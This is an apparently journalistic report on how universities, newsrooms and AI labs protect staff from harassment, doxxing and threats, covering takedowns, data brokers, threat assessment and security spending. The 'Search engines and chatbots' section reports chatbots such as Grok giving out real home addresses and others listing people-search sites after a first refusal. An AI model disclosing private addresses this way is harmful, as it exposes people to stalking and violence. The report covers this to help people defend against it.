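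Elephant in the Lab identifies independent support as one of the most urgent needs, particularly for researchers who face hostility inside their own institution. Of the two national services, SafeScience can alert the employer, which should bring practical help sooner, while Scicomm-Support can advise someone who does not want the employer to know.

Staff at frontier labs may not qualify for Scicomm-Support, which is for people at universities and non-university research institutions, or SafeScience, which is for people at Dutch universities. In the United States, Expert Voices Together gives researchers one-to-one crisis support, according to the National Academies' *Resources for Researchers and Scholars Under Threat in the United States*. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) lists outside help that AI researchers can use, including a helpline from the digital rights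 group Access Now. Neither Expert Voices Together nor the helpline can filter a lab's mailboxes or warn its guards.

### Why procedures fail

Targets often do not know that a procedure exists. In the German survey, doctoral researchers were more likely than professors to say they did not know how to deal with attacks, and women were more likely than men to say so. Junior staff probably have the fewest people to ask, so they would gain the most from clear instructions.

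Others know about the procedure but do not use it. UBC and SFU found that researchers hesitate to report attacks. The two universities recommend policies that let people report without fear of retaliation, of having their complaint dismissed or of damaging their careers. Stapley sees the same reluctance in newsrooms, especially among women and minority journalists, who are less often in management. Managers who hear no complaints may then think there is little abuse.

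Staff who report an attack may also be disappointed by the help they get. Josephine Schmitt of the Center for Advanced Internet Studies interviewed researchers who work on planetary health and found institutional support minimal and inconsistent, according to Elephant in the Lab. Emotional and practical help often came from peers, and the interviewees did not find legal departments very supportive. Several of the targets whom Doerfler and colleagues interviewed were also dismayed by the help they got. Neither study measures how often support fails, what share of targets tell their employer, or whether those who do fare better.

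Some procedures leave out people who are not employees. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, one of the newsrooms in Stapley's guide, had 600 full-time journalists and about 1,300 freelancers, so a policy for employees alone would have missed more than two thirds of its journalists. Stapley's guide does not cover freelancers and refers readers elsewhere, while PEN America includes them in almost every recommendation. University procedures can also leave out students and outside collaborators, and lab procedures can leave out contractors.

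Managers may also treat each attack as a separate event. PEN America gives the example of several employees who have the same stalker but each tell a different manager, so nobody sees the pattern. The Science Media Centre encourages researchers to report worrying messages even when they feel relatively unaffected, because the next target may be a colleague. These reports can only help protect colleagues if they are collected in one place.

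An employer can find many of these faults before an attack. IPI's *Mapping Your Newsroom Now* (2021), a worksheet for editors, includes questions about whom a target should tell and how the target would know this. If two people in a newsroom give different answers, the procedure needs improvement.

### The same attack at three employers

Suppose Nora Feld, a fictional alignment researcher, argues on a podcast that chatbots should end conversations with users who are becoming dependent on them. On Tuesday an influencer posts a 20-second clip. By evening Feld has several hundred insults in her replies and her inbox. On Wednesday morning someone posts her home address, and another account suggests visiting her.

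At a university that follows the New Zealand guidance, Feld tells a colleague on Tuesday, who puts her in touch with the staff support specialist. Feld and the specialist complete the form together. Nobody has threatened her yet, so the first steps are modest. IT filters her work email, a colleague starts saving the posts, and the department's office learns where to send callers. The address makes the case much more serious, so on Wednesday the specialist calls security with Feld's agreement, and they consider whether her students are also at risk. The university offers her counselling and leave. A few weeks later, she and the specialist review what happened, and she learns how to reopen the case.

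If Feld were a newspaper's AI reporter, she could go to her editor or to HR. Tuesday's insults might not meet Stapley's threshold for escalation, unless they were part of a targeted smear campaign. Her editor would check on her, and the social media team could watch her accounts. The published address would meet the threshold by itself. The paper's policy would then determine which departments join the response and when someone must report back to her. Her editor would need her permission to contact the police. If she were a freelancer, she might get none of this support.

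Known incidents at frontier labs show only parts of the procedure. The other steps below are inferred from how large employers usually work, though a lab may well have written them down in an internal handbook.

| Step | What would probably happen at a lab | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the report | Feld tells her manager or the security team | Inferred |
| Judging the danger | Security staff look into the sender and decide whether the threat is credible | Documented at Anthropic, for threats against the company |
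| Contacting the police | Security staff file a report | Documented at Anthropic |
| Warning colleagues | The company messages staff and may tell them to stay inside | Documented at OpenAI, for a threat to its offices |
| Saving and filtering abuse | IT filters her work email; help with her personal accounts is less certain | Inferred |
| Mental-health care | She can see a counsellor through her health insurance or a staff assistance scheme | Inferred |
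| Closing the case | Security staff tell her that the threat has passed, perhaps with a review | Inferred |

The documented steps would help Feld most on Wednesday, when there is a possible threat for security staff to assess. They are much less certain to help on Tuesday. The known responses at Anthropic and OpenAI followed threats of violence, and several of the threats to Anthropic arrived in its own chat or support systems. Tuesday's insults are mostly on Feld's personal account and contain no threats. Her lab might not know about them unless she reported them, and her manager might treat them as a private matter. She could then lose a day when someone could have saved the evidence and checked how easily a stranger could find her address.

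## Getting posts and private details taken down

Suppose the account that published Nora Feld's home address posted it on X. If X removes the post, the address will still be on the website where the poster probably found it, and search engines and chatbots may still return it. Feld needs several companies to remove the address, and each has its own rules. Her employer can help with every request but cannot order any of the companies to act.

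### Reporting posts to a platform

The usual way to get a post removed is through the platform's report form. Feld, or a colleague helping her, chooses a category such as threats or private information and submits a link to the post. Moderators or software then check the post against the platform's rules. Platforms often ask for proof of identity before they remove a fake account, so the person being impersonated usually has to take part.

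The form works best for a single post that clearly breaks a rule, such as one that gives a stranger's home address. It helps much less with Tuesday's several hundred insults, few of which would break a rule on their own. Trionfi and Luque note in *Newsroom Best Practices for Addressing Online Violence against Journalists* that international law protects many attacks on journalists as free speech, including most insults against public figures. In the Canadian policy brief *How Universities Can Better Address Online Harassment*, Mathews, Tenove and colleagues want platforms to treat abuse more like spam, so that users can quarantine it instead of reporting or blocking it piece by piece. Quarantining would spare Feld from reading the insults, but everyone else could still see them.

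An institution can also escalate a report beyond the platform's ordinary form to a named contact or priority channel. PEN America advises newsrooms to file the public report first, then approach any professional contacts they have at the platform with the links, account names and screenshots ready. The contact can then look up the existing report, and the newsroom has a record if the platform doesn't act.

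How well removal requests work seems to depend partly on where the newsroom is. IPI found that newsrooms in Poland and Finland had a different experience with these requests than newsrooms in the UK and Germany, where platforms had local offices and staff who spoke the language. Editors wanted better ways to reach the platforms so that threats and doxxing would come down quickly.

The finding comes from what editors in 45 newsrooms said in 2018, not from measured removal times. Local staff may be only part of the explanation, because Germany had just begun to apply the NetzDG, a law that gave large platforms 24 hours to delete obviously illegal posts after a complaint. Even so, Trionfi and Luque report that editors had little hope of solving the problem mainly through the platforms.

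Some platforms have since become harder to work with. Twitter, now X, dissolved its advisory council of outside safety groups in December 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would focus on illegal and very serious content, and that it would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them, which leaves more of the searching to the target and her employer. A contact at a platform may also leave or lose the authority to help, so an institution that relies on one person should check periodically that the person can still help.

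Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This could help a researcher whose attackers make sexual deepfakes of her, but the requirement doesn't cover posts that threaten her or publish her home address.

### Trusted flaggers in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people a stronger right to complain, but only about illegal content. Under Article 16, anyone can send a platform a notice that explains why a post is illegal and gives its exact online location. The notice normally includes the sender's name and email address and a statement that the sender believes the notice is accurate. The platform must make a timely decision, tell the sender the outcome, and explain how to challenge it.

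Article 22 adds a priority channel for "trusted flaggers". These are organisations that a national regulator has recognised as expert at identifying illegal content, independent of the platforms, careful and objective. Once one EU country recognises an organisation, platforms across the EU must give its notices priority and process them without undue delay. The flagger must publish a report on its notices at least once a year, and the regulator can withdraw its status if too many notices are inaccurate.

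A university or lab is unlikely to hold this status itself, but it can take a case to an organisation that does. HateAid, a German group that helps people facing online abuse, has been a trusted flagger since 2025. The advantage of such a group over a private contact is that the platform has a legal duty to look at its notice promptly.

The platform still makes the decision, and the Act doesn't require it to do so within a fixed number of hours. A smear or a pile-on of insults may be legal. A platform may also hide a post only in the countries where it is illegal, so attackers who live near a researcher in San Francisco could still see it.

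### How a home address gets listed

An attacker is likely to check people-search sites. These are one type of data broker, a company that collects and sells personal details. According to Consumer Reports' *Data Defense*, they combine public records, commercial data and social media into a profile under a person's name. A profile may show current and past addresses, phone numbers and supposed relatives. Some of this information is free, and the rest usually costs a small fee.

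The suspect in the 2025 shootings of Minnesota lawmakers allegedly used data brokers to find his targets' addresses, according to a *Wired* report cited in *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026).

Brokers also buy data from each other, so deleting one copy can leave others untouched. Sometimes a deletion does carry over to other brokers. EasyOptOuts, a removal service, sends requests to 134 brokers and expects 42 more to drop the data because they get it from the first group. But a deleted profile can return weeks or months later, when the site next takes in a public record or another broker's file.

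### What removal services achieve

A removal service searches data brokers' sites for a customer's details, sends opt-out requests and repeats the process periodically. PEN America recommends that newsrooms subsidise such a service for their staff.

Consumer Reports tested seven of these services between May and September 2023 with the digital safety company Tall Poppy. The testers found 332 listings for 28 volunteers from California and New York on 13 widely used people-search sites, then signed up four volunteers to each service. They checked again after a week, a month and four months, by which time 117 listings (35%) were gone. For four more volunteers, the testers filled in every site's opt-out form by hand, which removed 33 of 47 listings (70%).

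*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of services that remove personally identifiable information (PII). In the test, 71 people in the United States, mostly students, each used one of four services for 30 days. On average, the services removed 48.2% of the records they had found for each person.

Applied to 100 listings, the measured rates give these results:

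| Method | Test | Time allowed | Gone | Still up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven services combined | Consumer Reports | Four months | 35 | 65 |
| Optery, the best of the seven | Consumer Reports | Four months | 68 | 32 |
| Opting out by hand | Consumer Reports | Four months | 70 | 30 |
| Four services, average per person | He and colleagues | One month | 48 | 52 |

The first row is probably the best guide to what an employer gets if it picks a service without checking its record. The testers checked the sites directly, while He and colleagues relied on the services' own status reports and counted "not found" as a success. One member of He's team did, however, subscribe to all four services and confirm that the reported removals were real.

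Both tests have weaknesses. Consumer Reports gave the services little information about each volunteer and ignored the services' follow-up questions, so a diligent customer might do better. But the testers did not recheck listings after they disappeared, so any that came back still count as removed. With four volunteers per service, the rankings are rough, though some of the gaps are very large. EasyOptOuts removed 65% for $19.99 a year, while ReputationDefender's $99 plan removed 6%.

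Counting listings can also make the protection look better than it is, since an attacker needs only one correct address. The average volunteer who used a service began with about 12 listings and still had nearly eight after four months. All 28 still appeared on at least some of the sites. Removal makes an address slower to find, which may deter someone who is briefly angry but is unlikely to stop a determined stalker.

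The services also find many records that may belong to someone else. Participants in the study by He and colleagues recognised only 41.1% of the records as their own, though the true share may be higher because they were unsure about some of the others. A monthly email reporting dozens of removals can still reassure a customer more than it should, since some of the removed records may be about other people.

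Customers have to trust the service with the same details they want to hide. Consumer Reports found that some services' privacy policies let them transfer customers' data if the company is sold, and that some advertise on people-search sites or work with them. An employer buying subscriptions for a team should ask about both before handing over names and addresses.

Opting out by hand did best in the Consumer Reports test, and it can be quick if limited to the main sites. A student working with van Kempen and colleagues sent deletion requests to 322 brokers in about 25 hours, or 4.6 minutes each. At that speed, the 13 sites in the Consumer Reports test would take an hour. Half a day is a safer estimate, because the student was unusually good with computers and some people-search sites deliberately make opting out difficult. An employer could have a trained colleague do the main sites by hand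 with the researcher and leave the smaller brokers to a paid service.

### California's single deletion request

A legal right to opt out doesn't seem to help much if people have to use it one broker at a time. In the Consumer Reports test, 36% of the Californians' listings came down, compared with 43% of the New Yorkers', although California had a strong privacy law and New York had none. The sample is too small to show that Californians fared worse, but the test showed no benefit from the law.

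In late 2025, van Kempen and colleagues asked those 322 registered brokers to delete the data of an invented Californian. Only 97 reported what they had done. Some said they had deleted his data, which was impossible because he did not exist. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people in the study. Because the identities were fake, the researchers could not test whether brokers delete a real person's data. Brokers that did not report back may also have assumed that an automatic confirmation page was enough.

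California's Delete Act replaces these separate requests with one. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which covers every registered broker. Users prove they live in California and enter identifiers such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, which DROP turns into scrambled codes. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches, so they learn who made a request only if they already hold that person's details.

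Brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August 2026. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers*, they must process them at least once every 45 days and report the result within another 45 days. The repeated checks should catch details that a broker deletes and later buys again, which is an advantage over a single opt-out form.

Brokers can be fined $200 per request for each day they fail to delete data, so one that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here* predicts that brokers will comply, but the group co-sponsored the law, and the penalties it lists were for failing to register rather than failing to delete data. Those penalties ranged from about $35,000 to $56,600, and one broker agreed to stop operating through 2028.

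CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 Californians had signed up by early October 2026 for DROP, its data deletion system, which covers over 650 brokers. According to the agency, at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of users, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70%. These early results are promising, but they come from brokers' own reports and don't show what share of existing records brokers deleted. The agency also says the results cover the first three months, although it published them only about two months after processing began. In mid-November, van Kempen and colleagues still considered the system's effectiveness unknown.

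For someone worried about doxxing, the system's biggest gap is public records. Brokers can keep publicly available information, and a homeowner's address may be in county property records. The system could therefore delete much of a person's marketing data but leave the home address an attacker wants. It may still remove copies of the address that came from shops or apps. Another gap is brokers that have not registered. He and colleagues found that 71.7% of the 1,759 brokers covered by ten removal services were on none of the registers kept by California and three other states, though some may not have been required to register.

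Another law, signed in September 2026, will widen Californians' general right to deletion from 1 January 2027. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that businesses will have to delete data they obtained from third parties as well as data they collected from the customer. They may keep a list of people who asked for deletion, so that they don't add the same details again when they next buy data. The law could reduce the amount of data that reaches brokers, but people must still ask each business separately.

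DROP is free and should suit the many lab employees who live around San Francisco, but only California residents can use it. For people elsewhere, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Californians get new data broker opt out tool* suggests paid services or opting out by hand. Because a request can take 90 days, Feld needed to make hers months before the podcast. An employer could mention DROP when a researcher joins or first agrees to speak in public.

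### Search engines and chatbots

Google lets people request the removal of search results that show their home address, phone number or email address. In the EU and the UK, people can also ask search engines to drop certain outdated or irrelevant results from searches for their name. Both options make the information harder to find, but neither deletes the page. Anyone with the link can still open it, and other search engines may still list it.

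Chatbots can make the attacker's search even shorter. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes how the technology site Futurism tested Grok, xAI's chatbot. Futurism entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Some prompts contained little more than the name and the word "address". Grok returned a correct, current home address for at least 10 of the people and a current work address for four others. At least some of its answers cited a data broker as the source.

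Sherman then asked Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address. All four refused, but this was a much easier test because the question named nobody. We can't tell from these refusals what the same chatbots would do if given a real name, a city and a plausible excuse.

Gemini also refused at first, but it named several people-search sites when Sherman next asked where else to look. ChatGPT first described the kinds of places where addresses appear and warned about stalking. It named ten brokers only after a further request. An ordinary web search would give the same names, so the added danger is modest. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

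If a chatbot finds an address by searching the web, removing the broker's listing should eventually remove the address from its answers too. If the model learned the address during training, deleting the page will not help, and the developer has to block the answer. Someone assisting Feld should enter her name in the main search engines and chatbots, save any answer that contains her address, and look for the source. They should try to get the source removed first, because that may fix several results.

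### What frontier labs can do

It is unclear whether any frontier lab pays for data removal for ordinary safety staff, since such a benefit might appear only in internal documents. Labs could buy it without difficulty because some removal services sell bulk subscriptions to employers. Price is a poor reason to limit the service to executives, since at the 2024 prices that Consumer Reports lists, covering 300 people would cost about $6,000 a year with EasyOptOuts and $75,000 with Optery's most expensive plan.

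A subscription would do the same job as the newsroom measure if it were offered in writing to every employee. It could still fail the last of the four tests, because it might end when an employee leaves. Brokers could then list her address again while people are still angry with her.

The labs' contacts at platforms are just as uncertain. Companies of this size probably have contacts at Meta, Google and Reddit through advertising, business deals or former colleagues. But a contact who can arrange a partnership may have no say over moderation, and a junior researcher may not know that the contact exists. She needs a written procedure that specifies who will escalate a post and how soon.

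Much of the public hostility towards lab staff has appeared on X, including the #keep4o posts and Musk's remark about Amanda Askell. Reporting such posts raises a problem for labs that universities and newsrooms do not have, because X belongs to the same company as xAI, a rival lab. An Anthropic employee who reports a post is asking a competitor's sister business for help. xAI bought X in March 2025, and both have been part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

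This does not show that X treats rivals' staff worse, and X has commercial reasons to remove threats no matter who receives them. Yoel Roth complained that Twitter left threats against him online, but he was a former employee of Twitter, not of a competitor. The conflict of interest probably matters least for clear violations reported through the ordinary form. It probably matters more for escalation, because help from a named contact is a favour that X can refuse without explanation, and it would matter most if the pile-on began with a post by Musk.

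A rival lab may also hesitate to send X the details that would support a report, such as confirmation that an address is correct or a list of the employees at risk. An outside organisation could submit the report instead, and in the EU, X is legally required to prioritise reports from trusted flaggers. Elsewhere, the lab may have to use the public form and keep careful records.

A lab directly controls only its own products. If a user threatens an employee in a conversation with Claude, Anthropic can close the account, keep the messages as evidence and report the user to the police. OpenAI can do the same with ChatGPT, but neither company can close that person's account on X or Reddit. Losing access might make an already angry user angrier, so the people assessing the threat should have a say in when the lab closes the account.

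Google and Meta can do more because they also run large platforms, including Google Search, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Their safety staff might be able to get help from colleagues who moderate those platforms, although it is unclear whether they receive any special treatment.

Every lab can also decide how its own chatbot responds to requests for private addresses, and a rule that protects everyone would cover its staff. But Feld's employer cannot change another company's model, so if Grok gives out her address, the employer has to ask xAI to stop it.

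## Physical protection and the monitoring of threats

Once Nora Feld's address is public, nobody can be sure of removing every copy, so her employer has to judge whether anyone is likely to come to her home and what to do about it. Security staff call this a threat assessment. More is known about how the labs handle this than about any of their other measures, because Anthropic has advertised the jobs, spoken to reporters about the work and disclosed part of the cost.

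### From a hostile post to a guard

No employer can guard everyone who receives abuse. The guards who patrol the OpenAI and Anthropic campuses earn about $22 an hour, according to a union leader quoted by Daniel Boguslaw in The American Prospect. At that rate, guarding one house day and night would cost about $193,000 a year in wages alone, or about $7,400 for two weeks. Trained bodyguards cost far more. An employer can afford two weeks of guarding for the few people who need it, if it can identify them.

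Anthropic's May 2026 job advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst* describes in unusual detail how a lab tries to monitor threats. The analyst watches social media, web forums and commercial monitoring services for threats, and sorts through worrying messages. Most abuse probably prompts no further action, because nothing in it suggests an attack.

For the rest, the analyst tries to identify the author in order to check whether that person lives nearby or has a history of violence. Identification is much easier when the threat arrives through the company's own product. The San Francisco Focal reports that in the five San Francisco cases that began in Claude or customer support, Anthropic could give police identifying details such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses. The analyst has much less information about who is behind an anonymous account on X.

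Next the analyst looks for signs that the person is moving towards violence. The advertisement lists experience with methods such as TRAP-18 and WAVR-21, two checklists that threat assessors use. TRAP-18 is designed for assessing people who might commit ideological violence. Eight of its 18 items are warning behaviours, such as preparing for an attack, becoming fixated on a target or telling someone else about a plan. The other ten are longer-lasting characteristics, such as a personal grievance. WAVR-21 has 21 items and covers violence at work. Both help an assessor reach a judgement, but neither gives a probability of attack. The analyst also has to weigh facts that lower the risk, which might include a steady job or a family.

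The grade then determines the response. If the grade is low, the analyst might keep the file and review it in a month. If it is higher, the employer might give reception the person's photograph and check the locks at the target's home. If an attack seems likely soon, the employer calls the police, posts a guard or moves the target to a hotel.

The account that suggested visiting Feld does not use a real name. If the analyst finds that its owner lives abroad and had never mentioned her before, better locks may be enough, along with a call asking the local police to treat any emergency report from her address with caution. If the owner lives 20 miles away and has written about her for months, she should probably sleep somewhere else that night.

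Real cases can be harder to interpret. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man in Anthropic's lobby who told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He showed the guard an envelope with the executive's name on it and said he needed to warn someone. He may have been making a threat, or he may have believed he was preventing a murder. The guard had to respond before anyone could find out which, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest.

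Attackers are also very rare, so false alarms are inevitable. Suppose 1,000 people send a lab menacing messages and one of them would attack. A method that spots attackers nine times out of ten and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 50 harmless people and probably the attacker. These numbers are invented, and real methods may do better or worse, but most of the people flagged would still be harmless. False alarms matter little if the response is a note in a file or a photograph at reception, but they matter a good deal if the response is armed police.

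### Anthropic's security teams

Anthropic's Global Safety, Intelligence and Security team handles bodyguards, investigations, travel, events and crisis management. The company has had round-the-clock security since 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Lin cites. It also runs a security operations centre, where staff follow alerts about possible dangers. In *Inside a Modern GSOC*, a webinar from samdesk, which sells such alerts, two of Anthropic's security managers discuss how they test monitoring tools for speed and accuracy.

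The team's job advertisements show how the work has grown. In October 2025, Anthropic advertised for a *Protective Intelligence Specialist* to build a threat management programme and investigate "persons of interest". By June 2026, it had a protective intelligence team to deal with dangerous individuals and was advertising for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead*, at $220,000 to $275,000, to run a separate programme on wider dangers, including terrorism, crime and spying by foreign states.

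In August 2026 the company advertised for another intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000, to investigate specific threats and "help keep Anthropic's employees ahead of a rapidly evolving threat landscape", Boguslaw reports. The salary is about what it would cost in wages to keep one guard at one house for a year, so an analyst who can rule out even a few unnecessary guards is good value.

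Anthropic told the Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process" so that it can notice escalation early. This probably means that analysts keep a file on each person and add new messages and incidents to it. The files would also help them notice when one person is bothering several employees.

According to the Journal, the company was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. This is some evidence that the process identifies people who later cause trouble, but its strength depends on how many people the company tracks, which it has not published. Several matches would be much stronger evidence if the company tracks 20 people than if it tracks 5,000.

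### What OpenAI told its staff

OpenAI's alert of November 2025 is the clearest public example of a lab protecting ordinary employees. WIRED reported that the company's communications team posted three pictures of the suspect on Slack. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat. The company told employees to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo.

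These instructions cost almost nothing and protected a receptionist as much as a director. They were also specific enough to follow, and they covered badges and company sweatshirts, which a stranger could use to recognise an employee on the street. But they depended on knowing who the suspect was, and would have done little against an unknown person who already had a researcher's home address.

The man's former group, Stop AI, said that it had expelled him after he assaulted another member. It had told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and it also took steps to notify security staff at the major labs. It is unclear whether OpenAI first heard of him this way, but other protesters were best placed to notice that he was becoming dangerous.

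Guards also matter. When the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's gate reached OpenAI's headquarters in April 2026, security staff approached him, and police recovered incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the prospectus discloses

The best figures on spending come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*, checked the sums against the filing. In 2025, Anthropic spent $2,745,874 on personal security for Dario Amodei, more than four times his salary, and $1,293,629 on security for his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The total was just over $4 million, not counting $97,055 for private flights that Dario's security programme required.

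The money paid for personal protection, surveillance of their homes, and cars with drivers. The board approved the spending after an outside security firm studied the risks to both. It cited growing media attention and "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns". In 2026 the company began providing security for its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, but has not disclosed the cost.

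Anthropic describes these arrangements as comparable to those at other prominent technology companies, but Meta spends far more. Lin reports that in 2025 Meta spent about $8.5 million directly on Mark Zuckerberg's security and gave him another $14 million to protect himself and his family. The total of $22.5 million is about eight times what Anthropic spent on Dario Amodei. Fortune had earlier found that Meta spent more on guarding Zuckerberg than Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet spent on their chief executives. Zuckerberg was famous long before the current AI boom, so Meta's spending is a poor measure of the danger from AI's opponents. No comparable figure for OpenAI seems to be public.

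The prospectus contains much less about other employees. It acknowledges threats to their safety, but neither Lin nor Dina reports that it includes any security benefit for staff below the chief financial officer.

That lack of disclosure is weak evidence. US rules require listed companies to disclose personal security for their top executives because it counts as part of the executives' pay. No such rule covers a guard outside a researcher's flat, whose wages would be recorded under general expenses. Anthropic could have protected 50 researchers in 2025, or none, without the public learning of it.

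### How far down the protection reaches

The October 2025 advertisement covers threats to "executives and other personnel", and the May 2026 one refers to the company's people in general. Anthropic's *Event Security Program Coordinator* advertisement is for someone to set up security for its events around the world, which should help any researcher who speaks at one. But these advertisements describe a new employee's duties and are not commitments to the rest of the staff.

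| Protection | Who has it, on the public record |
| --- | --- |
| Bodyguards, home surveillance and drivers | Dario and Daniela Amodei |
| Personal security services, details undisclosed | Krishna Rao, since 2026 |
| Guards at the office | Everyone in the building |
| Warnings with pictures and instructions | OpenAI staff in San Francisco, in November 2025 |
| Investigation of people who make threats | Anthropic's executives and "other personnel" |
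| Security at company events | Anthropic's events programme |
| A security check of the home | Anthropic lists it under executive protection; nothing public for other staff |
| A guard or hotel room after doxxing | Nothing public for ordinary staff |

Ordinary staff therefore seem well protected at the office, and the company probably investigates serious threats against them once it learns of them. It is less clear whether the company protects them at home, where doxxing puts them at risk.

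In September 2026, the guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay, and Anthropic emailed its whole staff to say that it would be best to work from home. This was sensible advice for most employees, but anyone whose address was circulating among angry strangers might have been less safe at home than at the office.

Monitoring may also miss threats against junior staff. Analysts will notice threats against Dario Amodei because they search for his name, but they will notice threats against Feld only if they search for hers or she reports them. A lab could catch many of these threats with little effort by adding a researcher's name to its searches, with her consent, before a podcast or a controversial paper comes out.

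California requires most employers to have a written workplace-violence plan, so the labs presumably have one. The plan doesn't have to include a commitment to send guards to employees' homes, though, and no lab appears to have published such a commitment.

### Does the monitoring treat protest as a threat?

Boguslaw objects that Anthropic is building a system to watch people who lawfully oppose it. The August advertisement, like the June one, lists "activism" alongside terrorism and crime among the threats that the new specialist will track. He also quotes a security manager at Anthropic who wants to move from reacting to threats to predicting them, which Boguslaw calls "pre-crime". He finds this hard to reconcile with the company's refusal, earlier in the year, to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

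His main example comes from an interview with samdesk. While an Anthropic executive was visiting a large city, samdesk gave the security team about an hour's warning that a protest would start earlier than planned. The team changed the executive's route and used a service entrance at the hotel. Security Magazine's *Inside a Modern GSOC* (2025) dates the samdesk event to June 2025, and the manager said the episode had happened "last year". If so, Anthropic was monitoring protests in 2024, well before the firebombing of Altman's home. The monitoring therefore did not begin in response to the attacks of 2026, though they may explain why it has grown.

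The example shows that Anthropic watches protests, but not that it did anything to the protesters, who were free to demonstrate and lost only the chance to confront an executive. Many employers would want to know that a crowd was about to gather outside a hotel where their staff were staying. None of the people in the individually described police reports appears to have come to Anthropic's attention for attending a lawful protest. These people include a customer who wanted a refund and a user who claimed to have bought a rifle.

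The objection is stronger for files on individuals. A person of interest has no obvious way to learn that a file exists, correct it or have it deleted. The advertised jobs also involve building relationships with police and sharing information with them. If an analyst lists a peaceful organiser alongside people who have threatened murder, and a police officer later sees the list, the organiser could suffer for something legal. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and no published rule to prevent it.

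Anthropic could reduce the problem by monitoring events but opening files on people only for conduct such as threats, stalking or trespass, and by setting a date for deleting files on people who do nothing further. This would probably reduce safety very little, since the warning behaviours in a checklist like TRAP-18 concern what a person does and plans, and don't include holding a strong opinion about AI. It might even make staff safer. Stop AI reported one of its own members to the police and the labs, and activists may be less willing to make such reports if they believe the labs treat them all as suspects.

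Monitoring poses a further difficulty for safety staff, some of whom share the protesters' fears about AI. The June advertisement lists "insider risk" directly after activism, so the programme that warns of outside threats also tracks possible threats from employees. A researcher who resigns and joins a demonstration could be monitored by the team that used to protect them.

### When the company reports a user to the police

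The dispute over monitoring has centred on the August message to Claude about a rifle and Dario Amodei. Anthropic closed the sender's account and told the police who he was, but refused to show them the conversation, citing its internal policy. Boguslaw objects that the company reported a man for what he had said and then withheld the evidence.

Anthropic told police that a man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The man told reporters he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. Police who have only the company's summary cannot judge the tone of the exchange or see what came before it, which is a fair criticism of this case. The full conversation might have quickly shown whose account was closer to the truth.

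The company may have made the police get a warrant for the messages to protect the user's privacy, but it has not said so. Its practice seems to vary. The police report on the July bomb threat quotes the user's words at length. In November, the company gave the FBI a man's message and his details after he told Claude from South Korea that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, according to Kim Dong-hyun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24.

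The Korean case also shows how a false alarm can take up police resources. The man wrote the message on 24 November. Eight days later, on 2 December, police officers came to his flat near Seoul while a special unit stood by. They found no explosives, he said he had been angry about Claude's answers, and the police closed the matter on the spot. If he had been a real bomber in San Francisco, only the guards at the door could have stopped him during a delay that long.

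The Anthropic employee who reported the rifle message told police that he did not feel personally at risk, but that the company does not dismiss threats and wanted this one on record. In July the company's analyst reported the bomb threat despite not finding it credible. A record can be useful if the same person later makes another threat, possibly against someone else. It is less clear how the company decides which users lose their accounts. The Oklahoma customer who threatened to come with his pistol says he still uses Claude, although security staff judged his threat credible, while the man who said he was joking lost his account.

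Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, gave a less flattering explanation, which is that AI companies face serious liability if they keep quiet and a crime follows. He added that as the companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets. Most of the harm from a needless report falls on the user rather than the company.

OpenAI's decision not to report a ChatGPT user to the police in 2025 is the best argument for reporting early. Some of its staff wanted to alert the police, Mother Jones (2026) reports, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet its threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI closed the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The local police already knew of other worrying behaviour, so a report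 might not have prevented the killings, but it would have given them one more reason to act.

It is also easy to read too much into that case, because nobody knows how many other users OpenAI considered and rightly left alone. A rule that would have flagged this user might have sent police to thousands of harmless people. The case does show that "imminent" is a demanding test, since people can take months to move from talk to violence.

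Anthropic's test is less clear. Its policy allows it to give users' details to the police in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury, according to Lin Ran and Yang Zi (2026) of the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Markus Brinsa (2026) argues in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company has published no threshold for doing so. An emergency rule is also hard to apply to a threat that the company's own analyst did not believe. The company does report threats against other people. Constantin (2026) wrote in October, in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, that Florida deputies had arrested a woman after Anthropic reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

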